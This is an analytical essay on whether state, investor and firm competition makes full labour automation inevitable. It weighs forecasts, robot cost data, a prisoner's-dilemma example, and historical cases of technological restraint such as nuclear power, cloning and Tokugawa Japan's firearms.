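# Whether Competition Between States, Investors and Firms Makes Full Automation Inevitable

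## What full automation and inevitability mean

Full automation means that machines produce all goods and services without needing human labour. People might still work for pleasure or company, but production would not depend on it. No country is close to this state, but some writers think it is inevitable, meaning that economies will reach it whatever voters, workers or governments prefer. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that bans can delay full automation but cannot prevent it.

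Three pressures are supposed to make full automation inevitable. States compete with one another, and a government that leaves a powerful technology to its rivals risks losing wealth and military strength. Private investors have committed very large sums to artificial intelligence and want a return. Firms cut costs independently, and thousands of decisions like replacing ten clerks with software add up, even though no manager is deciding for the economy as a whole. Much of this comes from competitive pressure, meaning the market share, capital, territory or influence that an actor loses if its rivals adopt something and it does not.

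If competition between states, between investors, or between firms would each be enough to bring about full automation by itself, then full automation is overdetermined, meaning it would still happen if one of these pressures were removed. Showing that several pressures exist does not establish this, because the remaining ones might not be enough.

### Tasks, jobs and three stages

A task is a unit of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks, so machines can take over some parts of a job and leave the others. Labour market research by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, gives the example of teaching, where AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. *O\*NET*, a database that many such studies rely on, lists the tasks in around 800 American occupations. Software may read mammograms better than a radiologist does, but according to *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay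 on human-like AI, the job has twenty-six other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient or agreeing on a care plan with other doctors.

Augmentation is technology that makes a worker more productive without replacing the worker. The same technology can automate a task and augment the worker whose job includes that task. Software that reads mammograms automates a task, but it augments the radiologist as long as the hospital keeps them for the rest of the job. Augmentation can still cost other people their jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) mentions a coding agent that lets one senior engineer do the work of a five-person team. Unless the firm finds five times as much work, it needs fewer engineers, though it still needs one. Heavy job losses can therefore occur far short of full automation, which requires automating every task in every job.

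An economy must pass through three stages to become fully automated: machines can do every task, they can do it more cheaply than people, and someone actually uses them. These stages can be decades apart, and an argument that an economy will reach one does not show that it will reach the next.

A robot with a camera and AI can do the central task of a welder's job, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the work. Automating those tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing a person, according to the Korean journalist 최 (2026), who reported on a study by Anthropic in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. Even if the cost fell far enough, employers would still have to install the machines, and regulations or customers' preferences could hold them back. Packing is closer to full automation because robots can do 97% of the work at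 a competitive cost.

According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can currently perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which make up 34% of working hours, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. This forecast depends on the assumption about prices, and a burst of cheap manufacturing would shorten the wait.

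In office work, the obstacle is more often at the stage of use. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers had compared what AI could do in theory with what people used it for at work, and found that use lagged well behind. They attributed the lag to legal constraints, the limits of the models, missing software tools and the need for people to review the output. They also expected the lag to be temporary, but data on what AI can do cannot confirm that prediction about its use.

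Forecasts often blur these stages. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was when the same would hold for every *occupation*, which the survey called "full automation of labor". Both came with the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so both covered capability and cost but not use. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation is made of tasks, the two dates should be close, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues could not explain the gap of some 70 years. One of their guesses is that some respondents took the question about occupations to require adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting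 and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, also describes the later date as requiring "economic deployment".

The survey is now three years old, and its dates matter less than how much they depend on wording. Rephrasing the question moved the answer by two generations. Both questions also exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. People who call full automation inevitable include such work, so even a confident answer to the survey would not establish their claim.

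### What machines do in late 2026

The newest AI agents can do some very difficult work but still fail at some ordinary work. Before its release in November, Claude Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, from architecture to video, and human judges decide whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. In less than a year, the best agent's score rose from 2.5% of projects to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though agents still could not do some work, such as transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game. Anthropic has since reported a score of 41.3%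 for Fable 5.2, which Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, warns is not a share of the world's jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the projects are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession. At the research organisation Epoch AI, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the staff's own regular tasks, including graphic design and research planning, and the leading models scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two strongest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Robots can do much of the work in driving and warehouses, though often only in settings that suit them. They can do little of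 the work in nursing or general repair, even under highly controlled conditions.

### Four strengths of "inevitable"

None of this settles what will happen later. The word "inevitable" covers claims about the future that differ widely in strength, so evidence can refute one without weakening another.

An outcome is inevitable in the strict sense if it would happen under every choice people could realistically make. One realistic choice that leads to a different outcome is enough to refute a claim of inevitability. Full automation would not be inevitable, for example, if a group of governments could permanently forgo some part of it and accept the losses, or if customers would refuse to take some service from a machine at any price. This test depends heavily on what counts as realistic, because a defender of inevitability can dismiss almost any counterexample as something people would never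 do. The best check on such dismissals is the record of what states, unions and firms have managed to do in the past.

A more modest version holds that full automation is bound to happen *unless rivals coordinate*. A treaty that worked would be consistent with this version, but a country or firm that held back alone and did not lose by it would count against it. If broad enough agreements turned out never to hold, coordination would not be a realistic choice, and this version would become equivalent to the strict one.

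Others mean only that full automation is very likely. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) make a similar distinction about the broader belief that AI will transform society. People who hold the strong form think the transformation is certain, while those who hold the weak form think it is probable. Their example of the weak form is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said the outcome depended on current technological trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed.

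This version of the claim can be stated as a probability. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition covers only non-physical occupations, requires 90% of the useful tasks in each, and allows the system to cost up to five times as much as the human labour it matches. A machine could therefore meet the definition and still be too expensive to replace workers. A single counterexample would not refute such an estimate, but a run of comparable technologies that stalled despite strong backing, or a poor record for forecasts of this kind, would be a reason to lower it.

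The last version is that full automation is certain to happen eventually, and only the date is unknown. It is the hardest to test, since its defenders can count even a two-hundred-year ban as a delay. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His prediction could be proved wrong because he gave a date. Because this version has no date, it can't be tested that way, and it gives a government very little guidance on what to do in the next thirty years. Slow progress alone would not be evidence against it. Such evidence would have to concern permanent obstacles, such as a lasting preference for human work in some services, or obstacles that grow as automation advances.

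One complication affects all four. Fisher and Severini point out that belief in a coming transformation itself creates competitive pressure, because believers want to be first. A government convinced that its rivals will automate regardless has a reason to hurry, and its hurry then convinces the rivals of the same thing. A race between competitors who already hold this belief is therefore poor evidence that the race was unavoidable.

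### The prisoner's dilemma

The version of the inevitability argument that depends on coordination is based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if none had defected. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas apply it to firms that can replace their workers with AI. The figures below are invented but follow the rule in their model.

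Two firms each earn a profit of 10 while both keep their workers. A firm that automates saves 6 in costs, but its dismissed workers then spend 8 less. The two firms share the market equally, so each firm loses 4 in sales.

| | Firm B keeps its workers | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its workers** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| **Firm A automates** | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

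If firm B keeps its workers, firm A earns 12 by automating and 10 by holding back. If B automates, A earns 8 by automating and 6 by holding back. A therefore earns 2 more by automating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both automate and earn 8 each, when each would have earned 10 if both had kept their workers. Both firms can foresee this loss, but automating is still each one's best choice, because a firm that holds back alone still suffers from its rival's layoffs and forgoes the savings.

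A promise does not help either. Whatever B has promised, A still gains 2 by automating, and B knows it. The firms need something that changes the payoffs, such as a contract or law that imposes a penalty of more than 2 on any firm that automates.

The dilemma exists only when automating saves a firm between 4 and 8. If it saved less than 4, neither firm would automate. If it saved more than 8, both firms would earn more if both automated than if neither did, so they would have no reason to seek an agreement, however badly their workers fared. With more firms, the lower limit falls because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. Among eight equal firms, automating is profitable once it saves more than 1.

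Some rivalries only resemble a prisoner's dilemma. If a firm automating alone earned 9 instead of 12, with the other figures unchanged, each firm would prefer to keep its workers as long as the other did, and would automate only out of fear that the other was about to. A believable assurance would then be enough to keep both from automating, without any penalty. The firms in the table also choose only once, whereas rivals who face each other year after year can retaliate after a defection. That threat can sustain restraint if the rivals are few, patient and able to see what the others are doing.

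## The historical argument that useful technologies cannot be refused

The prisoner's dilemma shows how two rivals could automate against their own interests, but it cannot show that real societies behave that way. Barnett and colleagues look to history for evidence that they do. They hold a form of technological determinism, the view that human choices barely alter the course of technology. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom.

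Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, so technology has to develop in a certain order.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, somebody soon makes the next one. Inventors who have never met arrive at the same device, and so do societies that have had no contact.
3. Bans can delay a technology, but they fail if it gives its users a quick and very large advantage that nothing else provides.
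4. In the long run, machines that replace workers will outcompete tools that help workers.
5. Machines will therefore end up doing virtually all human jobs, whatever anyone decides now.

In places the authors are more cautious than this conclusion. They write that AIs able to replace people "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable", but a merely likely advantage cannot make anything inevitable. "Virtually all" jobs is also less than full automation, and creating such machines does not guarantee their use.

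All three authors founded Mechanize, a company that sells automation and whose stated aim at launch was "the full automation of the economy". It builds simulated workplaces where AI laboratories train their models on tasks such as finding the fault in an application, with the model's grade serving as the reward. In September 2026 Google completed a deal to hire staff from the company, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), and Besiroglu had already been at Google DeepMind since August. During the negotiations, Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026) reported that the deal would be worth more than $1.5 billion.

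The essay ends with a job advertisement for engineers who want to "accelerate the inevitable". In *Technocalvinism*, the fullest reply to the essay, Luke Drago finds this odd, because nobody needs to work for an outcome that is certain. He named the view after John Calvin, who taught that God had already decided who would be saved and who would be damned, yet preached constantly to convert people. But the advertisement is consistent with the essay, because Barnett and colleagues think people can change the date of full automation. They want it early because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth. Drago has a commercial interest too, as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to help individuals stay competitive at work.

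### Multiple discovery

Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. This rules out some orders of invention, but many inventions are within reach at any time, and people choose which ones to work on. As Drago puts it, an army does not need bigger arrows before it can make bigger shields. The American moon programme developed technology well ahead of commercial demand and gave the makers of integrated circuits a stable early market.

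Barnett and colleagues therefore need evidence that people soon invent whatever becomes feasible. They cite multiple discovery, in which several people make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom the essay quotes, considered this the dominant pattern in science and thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

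This is strong evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had taken up another trade, the world would still have had telephones at about the same time. Likewise, if an AI laboratory stops working on agents for reasons of conscience, another laboratory will probably build them.

Simultaneous discovery is much weaker evidence about whole societies. Hall and Héroult drew on the same chemistry, and both lived in countries where an inventor could patent a process and sell the product. Their example cannot show what would have happened if governments had forbidden the work or if nobody had wanted to pay for it. The record is also selective, because historians cannot count the discoveries that nobody made. The essay's AI example has a similar weakness. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train the language model GPT-4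 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. The gap was short, but the computing power existed only because people had chosen to buy it.

Some useful inventions go undeveloped for years even though nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses penicillin to argue that even minor obstacles can hold up a very valuable technology.

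The essay's comparison of the Aztecs with the Spanish avoids the problem of shared conditions, since the two peoples had developed separately for over 10,000 years. When they met in 1519, both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, the number zero and professional armies, which is good evidence that societies with similar problems often find similar solutions. However, the essay also lists the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently, and Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians think this was because they had no animals to pull carts. Drago doubts it, because people can push carts themselves, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded them instead of harnessing them.

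The Aztecs had the idea of the wheel but, whatever the reason, moved their goods without it. Multiple discovery concerns whether somebody will make an invention. The claim that full automation is inevitable is much larger, because full automation requires employers everywhere to use machines for every task.

Barnett and colleagues could reply that Mexico is full of wheels today. Drago anticipates this reply and calls it unfalsifiable, since any technology that a society lacks might still arrive later. A more specific problem is that the wheel spread to Mexico through conquest, when the Spanish brought carts, and the Aztecs did not converge on it by themselves. A society without close rivals can leave a useful device alone for a very long time, as Tokugawa Japan did when it restricted firearms. If contact with rivals is what ends such a refusal, then the argument for inevitability depends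 on competition, and the similar thinking of separate inventors adds little to it.

### Four attempts at restraint

Barnett and colleagues accept that some restraints on technology have worked. They think these restraints succeeded because people had a good substitute or had little to gain from the technology in the near term.

**Nuclear power** is Barnett and colleagues' example of a technology with substitutes. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from several cases of restraint, reports that Italy banned nuclear power and that safety regulation made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. Restraint has sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and led to thousands of deaths a year. Barnett and colleagues reply that countries could be strict about nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power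 do the same job for a similar price.

But the restraint itself caused part of the price difference. Technologies usually become cheaper by a constant fraction each time their total production doubles. If that fraction is 20%, a technology that has doubled five times costs about a third of what it did at first, while one that regulators halt after a single doubling still costs 80%. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper in this way until around 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction and builders had fewer chances to learn. By contrast, governments subsidised solar power while it was uncompetitive, and it became cheap enough to compete with fossil fuels. Drago concludes that people who dislike a technology can create the substitute for it. So whether a substitute exists, which affects whether a ban will work, depends partly on what people choose to develop.

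Even so, nuclear power is easier to refuse than AI. Much of its benefit is better public health, which no power company can charge for, whereas a firm that replaces its staff with AI keeps what it saves. AI may also pay off sooner. A comment on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, which would make it harder to win politicians' support for regulation.

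Nuclear weapons, which are vastly more powerful than conventional weapons, are the essay's main example of a technology without substitutes. Many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it, but most did not. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on technological restraint, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. The world's stockpile has also shrunk since the Cold War, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

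The case supports the claim that somebody will build a uniquely powerful weapon, but not that everybody will. Barnett and colleagues could answer that many of the countries that stopped had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, which is a kind of substitute, and that neither of the main Cold War rivals disarmed. Nuclear weapons are also an imperfect comparison because they deter an enemy without being fired, while a machine that can replace workers earns nothing until somebody uses it. The decades without nuclear war are therefore poor evidence that firms would leave such machines idle.

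Strong encryption fits the argument best. In the 1990s the US government classified it as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, which let the authorities read encrypted messages. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. The ease of copying may matter more here than the size of the advantage. Anyone can copy a program at almost no cost, but a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and a power station is impossible to hide.

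AI resembles both. Training a leading model takes large data centres, which a government could monitor, but the finished model is a file that people can copy. AI Impacts expects experience with nuclear power to be more relevant if powerful AI continues to need large facilities and easily tracked equipment. Even then, inspectors may find it hard to distinguish a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine.

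Two older examples in the essay have the same weakness. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but failed to contain Protestantism. Britain kept using its machines, and the monarchies wanted to control printing without giving it up. These failures show how hard it is to keep a technology from others who want it, not whether a society can decide to do without it. Secrets also don't always leak quickly, since China kept silk production from the West for centuries.

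Human cloning is the only case that Barnett and colleagues treat as an apparent counterexample. Countries have barely pursued cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though Grace thinks both would make them more competitive, and they have held back without explicitly coordinating. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Barnett and colleagues reply that clones would take decades or even centuries to give a country a meaningful advantage, and that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation.

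That is a reasonable answer, since a government that cloned its best physicists tomorrow would wait some thirty years for the first results, whereas a firm can benefit from new software within months. But the example of human cloning still weakens the general claim that people cannot control their technology. Rival states have all held back from cloning people for a generation, largely because people find it repugnant.

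### An exception that can be stated in advance

By this point the essay's claim about bans has become much narrower. The essay begins by arguing that humanity will develop technology in general in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, but ends by defending this only for technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago objects that no evidence could refute the narrower claim, because a technology's advantage is judged decisive if people develop it and too small if they don't.

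Meeting this objection requires judging the advantage before knowing the outcome. One form of geoengineering, for example, would release particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, a return of about $1,000 for each dollar spent. It would take effect within months or years, much faster than cutting emissions could cool the planet. Geoengineering appears to meet all the conditions in the essay, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented even small-scale research on it.

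Barnett and colleagues could answer that a cooler planet helps everybody, so the country that pays for it gains no advantage over its rivals. This answer is convincing, and it suggests a better version of the exception, which is that bans fail when those who adopt a technology can quickly take customers, capital or territory from those who do not. Anyone can check for this condition beforehand, and much of the work that AI can do meets it. For example, if a country forbids AI in software development, its developers will soon lose customers to foreign ones.

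The argument is harder to make for primary schools and law courts. A country that keeps human teachers and judges may pay more for them, but most of its pupils and lawsuits will not move abroad. Full automation includes these jobs, so the argument works only if refusing machines would be ruinous in every occupation, or if the combined extra cost of refusing them would be more than a country could afford.

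Regulators can also hold back a technology whose benefits are large and immediate. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts attributes this partly to incentives. Officials take the blame if they approve something harmful, but they get little credit for approving something useful and are rarely blamed for the benefits lost when they refuse.

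Grace's list of technologies that people have slowed down over safety or ethics is much longer. It includes fracking, genetically modified food and early research on recombinant DNA, which the researchers themselves suspended for a time. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace guesses that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces against them are "feebler than commonly thought".

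The strength of such lists as evidence depends on their cases, few of which researchers have examined closely. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contains three investigated cases, on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials, and classes the others only as plausible. Maas, who wrote *Paths Untaken*, has gathered about 160 candidates, many of which need further study. The reasons for abandoning a technology can be hard to establish. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but the poor batteries of the time would explain it at least as well.

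Most of the examples are also delays, or refusals by only some countries, so they do not count against the undated version of inevitability. Grace thinks people dismiss delays too quickly, and has noticed that they often assume a halt to AI is worthless unless it lasts forever. A forty-year ban would cover most of a person's working life and give governments time to decide how people without jobs should live.

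### Cleaning a room

History has little bearing on the premise that replacing workers beats helping them, which Barnett and colleagues support with an example about cleaning rooms. Giving the cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm would improve the work, but a person would still have to be in every room, which limits how many rooms get cleaned. If a humanoid robot did the whole job, a manufacturer could build a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once without any workers.

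The example shows that robots could remove the limit, but whether anyone buys them depends on the cost per room. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and cleans two rooms in that time, so that each room costs $10. A robot that cleans a room for $8 is cheaper. Now suppose new tools that cost $4 an hour let the cleaner do four rooms in that time. The cost falls to $6 a room, which is less than the robot's $8. The ability to build a thousand robots matters to this comparison only to the extent that mass production makes each one cheaper.

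Barnett and colleagues have a good answer if they are thinking of the distant future. The cost of robots can keep falling, but a cleaner has to earn enough to live on. Once a robot can clean a room for a few cents, a tool that still needs a paid person is unlikely to match that price. Barnett went further elsewhere, in a passage that Drago quotes, and put the chance that wages fall below subsistence level within a hundred years at two in three. But this answer relies on a forecast of prices, and robots are now cost-competitive for very few tasks.

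Better tools also reduce how much a firm saves per unit by removing the last worker. If the cleaner could supervise enough machines to clean forty rooms an hour, wages would come to only 50 cents a room. A hotel might well pay that to have somebody there to deal with a flood or an angry guest. The example also favours the essay because most guests only care that the room is clean, so it does not establish that "this logic applies to virtually every job", including those where the customer is paying for a person's attention or judgement.

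Drago proposes that developers build AI that helps people compete with full automation. Each worker could have a model trained on their data, which would draw on local knowledge that a general model lacks. Far more individuals than companies might buy such tools, and Drago expects their makers to learn faster as a result, as solar panel makers did. Developers could also build systems that are superhuman in one narrow field, like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

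Drago does not claim that these tools would stay competitive in every task forever, and the plan works only while ordinary people still earn enough to be attractive customers. Part of the case for it has also weakened since 2025, when Drago could dismiss autonomous agents as unreliable and point to assistants as the products that were already useful. The best agents now complete a much larger share of freelance projects to a professional standard. Drago gives good reasons to think that people can influence how automation happens, but weaker reasons to think that they can avoid full automation.

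### Why the same history supports both sides

The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that Bell had a rival and that Italy has done without nuclear power. They disagree about which cases resemble AI and how long a refusal has to last to count as a counterexample.

The disagreement is harder to resolve because unbuilt technologies are easy to overlook. The weapons that arms control failed to stop are well known, but a device that a committee rejected at the planning stage may be recorded only in an archive. *Paths Untaken* concludes that people underestimate how often restraint has happened. However, a researcher who sets out to collect examples of restraint will find them, and may then overestimate how common it is. Historians cannot estimate how often restraint works without knowing how many tempting technologies there have been, and no such count exists.

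Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge of AI cannot settle debates like this one, because they depend on how each side reads history. They illustrate this most clearly with the dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil took much of his data on the growth of complexity from Modis and saw exponential growth that would lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Modis saw an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so they could not determine from the data which of them was right. Modis's caution did not make him reliable either, since in 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

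The belief that automation is inevitable can help a company recruit, as well as spur its rivals to race. Few people can advance the most capable AI, as Drago points out, so a company that persuades them automation will happen anyway may make it happen sooner.

History may also be a poor guide because the ability to coordinate can change. Past bans failed with the treaties, inspectors and means of communication of their time, and bans with better ones might succeed. AI could help, for example by making it easier to check whether parties are keeping an agreement. However, institutions that can restrain great powers have usually taken generations to build, and AI is advancing much faster than that.

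## How rivalry between states pushes them to adopt technology

The Aztecs went without carts until the Spanish conquered them, which suggests that contact with rivals ends such a refusal. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a theory of why this happens, called military–economic adaptationism. According to this theory, competition for wealth and military power keeps societies on a fairly narrow technological path, even though people make every decision along the way. If Dafoe is right, full automation could happen without any government wanting it, provided it makes states richer or stronger.

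### Military–economic adaptationism

Many groups can ignore a new technology at first. But once one group uses it to become richer or better armed, its neighbours have to copy it or lose land, trade and people to that group. The technology spreads either way. Dafoe, by then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described this pressure in a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He recalled an old saying that technology merely opens a door, and added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

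Dafoe's mechanism affects even societies that never weigh their options, whereas the players in a prisoner's dilemma work out their best move. Societies that refuse a useful technology fall behind those that adopt it, whatever their reasons for refusing.

Dafoe describes several levels of selection, one inside another. People who want to make a new kind of art are at first limited only by their own ideas. To spread it everywhere, they need money and the tolerance of other groups, so culture and economic competition begin to matter. An economy lasts only as long as somebody can defend it, and even a society that defeats all its neighbours can ruin the land it lives on. The outer levels may not act for centuries, but when they do, they override the inner ones. The theory therefore leaves people free to choose in matters that barely affect wealth or defence, such as the style of their festivals.

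If rivalry spread technology only through defeat in war, it would do so slowly, because wars are rare. Dafoe thinks much of the effect comes from anticipation. A government can study a rival's weapons and copy them before any battle.

The theory is more plausible if states act on threats they anticipate, but, as Dafoe acknowledges, it is also harder to test. A minister who cites foreign rivals as the reason to automate may be responding to a real threat or may simply believe in national greatness.

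The same difficulty helps explain why scholars disagree about technological determinism. Historians who study a single invention, such as the bicycle, find rival designs, dead ends and people making choices, but rarely see a war or a bankruptcy forcing those choices. Scholars who compare whole centuries find steady trends that no individual seems able to alter. Dafoe thinks both can be right at their own scale, and compares the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the moon. People who had studied only wind and thrown stones would find that idea absurd because they could see nothing pulling the water.

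Dafoe's example of British electricity fits the economic half of the theory better than the military half, because high costs were enough to end the reliance on local power stations in peacetime. Britain had long used local stations, which suited its tradition of local government. In 1926 Parliament created the board that built the national grid, and the grid was running before the Second World War began. Dafoe dates the move to around the war, when he says the cost became excessive.

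Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence in *Rise of the war machines*. They recorded which of 46 military technologies, from types of armour to fortifications, were present in 373 societies over almost 10,000 years. The best predictors of change in military technology were the world's population, closeness to the trade routes across Eurasia, and the spread of iron and horse riding. A society's own size and the sophistication of its government made little difference. A society's weapons thus depended more on its surroundings than on its own character, as Dafoe's theory would predict.

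However, people near trade routes also learn about new weapons sooner, so the pattern does not prove that they adopted them out of fear. Turchin and colleagues also sampled societies only once a century, which is too coarse to reveal that one refused a weapon for forty years. The data concern weapons and fortifications, where refusal is most dangerous, so they are little help in judging whether a society must also farm, teach or settle lawsuits as its neighbours do.

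The political scientist Samuel Bagg accepts that Darwinian accounts of society contain insights but warns their keenest advocates against overreach. One reason for caution is that there are only about two hundred states, few of them great powers, and one general's mistake can decide a war. Natural selection works reliably on bacteria because billions of them live and die. Even if selection favours efficient states over thousands of years, an inefficient one could survive the next century.

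### Japan under the Tokugawa

Dafoe's main example is Japan, where the Tokugawa family held power as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1868. Dafoe says the shoguns "uninvented" firearms by gathering the gunsmiths in one place and paying them to make no guns, until the country had forgotten how to make them. Japan kept this up for about two hundred years, until American warships arrived and it no longer had a choice.

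Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) reports that Japanese historians have argued against the first half of this story since the 1980s. It traces the popular version to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Villagers kept guns throughout the period, mostly for hunting and driving animals off their crops. In 1687 the villagers of the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 firearms, while its warriors had 200. In the villages of Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the villages had 586 by 1836.

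Some of Dafoe's details are correct. The shoguns concentrated gunmaking in one authorised town and paid its smiths a stipend whether or not they produced anything. In Sakai, another centre of the trade, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year or fewer by the end of the century. Design also stagnated, and the flintlock, a more advanced firing mechanism known in Japan from 1643, never spread. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns survived in new roles, as farm tools for villagers and ceremonial objects for the warrior class.

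The corrected story still fits the theory. By 1638 the Tokugawa had defeated their enemies at home, and they fought no serious foreign war for the next two centuries. Better guns would have gained Japan nothing, so there was little pressure to adopt them. Japan is therefore not an example of a nation that gave up a decisive advantage while rivals threatened it.

The regional lords, some of whom had fought against the Tokugawa, would have gained from better guns. The shoguns restricted their weapons, made them travel regularly to the capital at great expense, and kept their wives and heirs there as hostages. The lords had no arms race for more than two hundred years because the shoguns, who were stronger than any of them, enforced the peace. *Guns and Government* (2017), a comparison of Japan with Europe, similarly concludes that stronger government did more than the arrival of guns to transform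 warfare in both places. Japan's experience partly supports the view that rivals can avoid a race if they coordinate, though today's great powers have no comparable authority above them.

### After Perry's ships

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy steamed into the bay near Japan's capital to open the country to trade. The ships moved against the wind without sails. Perry showed what their cannon could do and gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted a bombardment to stop. When they asked if the ships would return the following year, he said more would come.

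Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and in 1868 the Tokugawa lost power to a government that ruled in the emperor's name. This change, the Meiji Restoration, began an effort to catch up with the West. The new government sent people abroad to study Western industry, opened Japan's first railway in 1872 and defeated Russia in a war in 1905.

Dafoe regards this as unusually clear evidence because the steamships and cannon so obviously forced the change, though the details complicate it somewhat. Writers had been urging the shogunate to adopt foreign weapons since the 1820s, decades before Perry arrived, which supports what Dafoe says about anticipation. The historian Colin Jaundrill told Columbia University's Weatherhead East Asian Institute that most leading figures saw the need for military reform but disagreed about which kind. According to Romanchev (2024), the modern weapons that flooded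 the country were used in a civil war, not to repel foreigners. *A Military History of the Boshin War* (2020) describes how lords took up Western rifles during the fighting of 1868 and 1869, and how the new government then made the remaining lords adopt modern methods too.

Much of the pressure to adopt technology therefore came from rivals inside Japan, after the threat from outside had broken the old order. States could also respond differently to competitive pressure. Qing China faced the same Western navies and modernised more slowly. It lost several wars and some territory, but China survived.

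Japan could largely ignore Western technology for 214 years, from the expulsion of the Portuguese in 1639 to Perry's arrival in 1853. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, attributes this to the sea. A people on the open steppe of Central Asia would have constantly feared invasion and could not have fallen so far behind. The sea protected Japan only until foreigners built ships that could cross it easily, so the length of the delay depended as much on foreign progress as on Japanese decisions.

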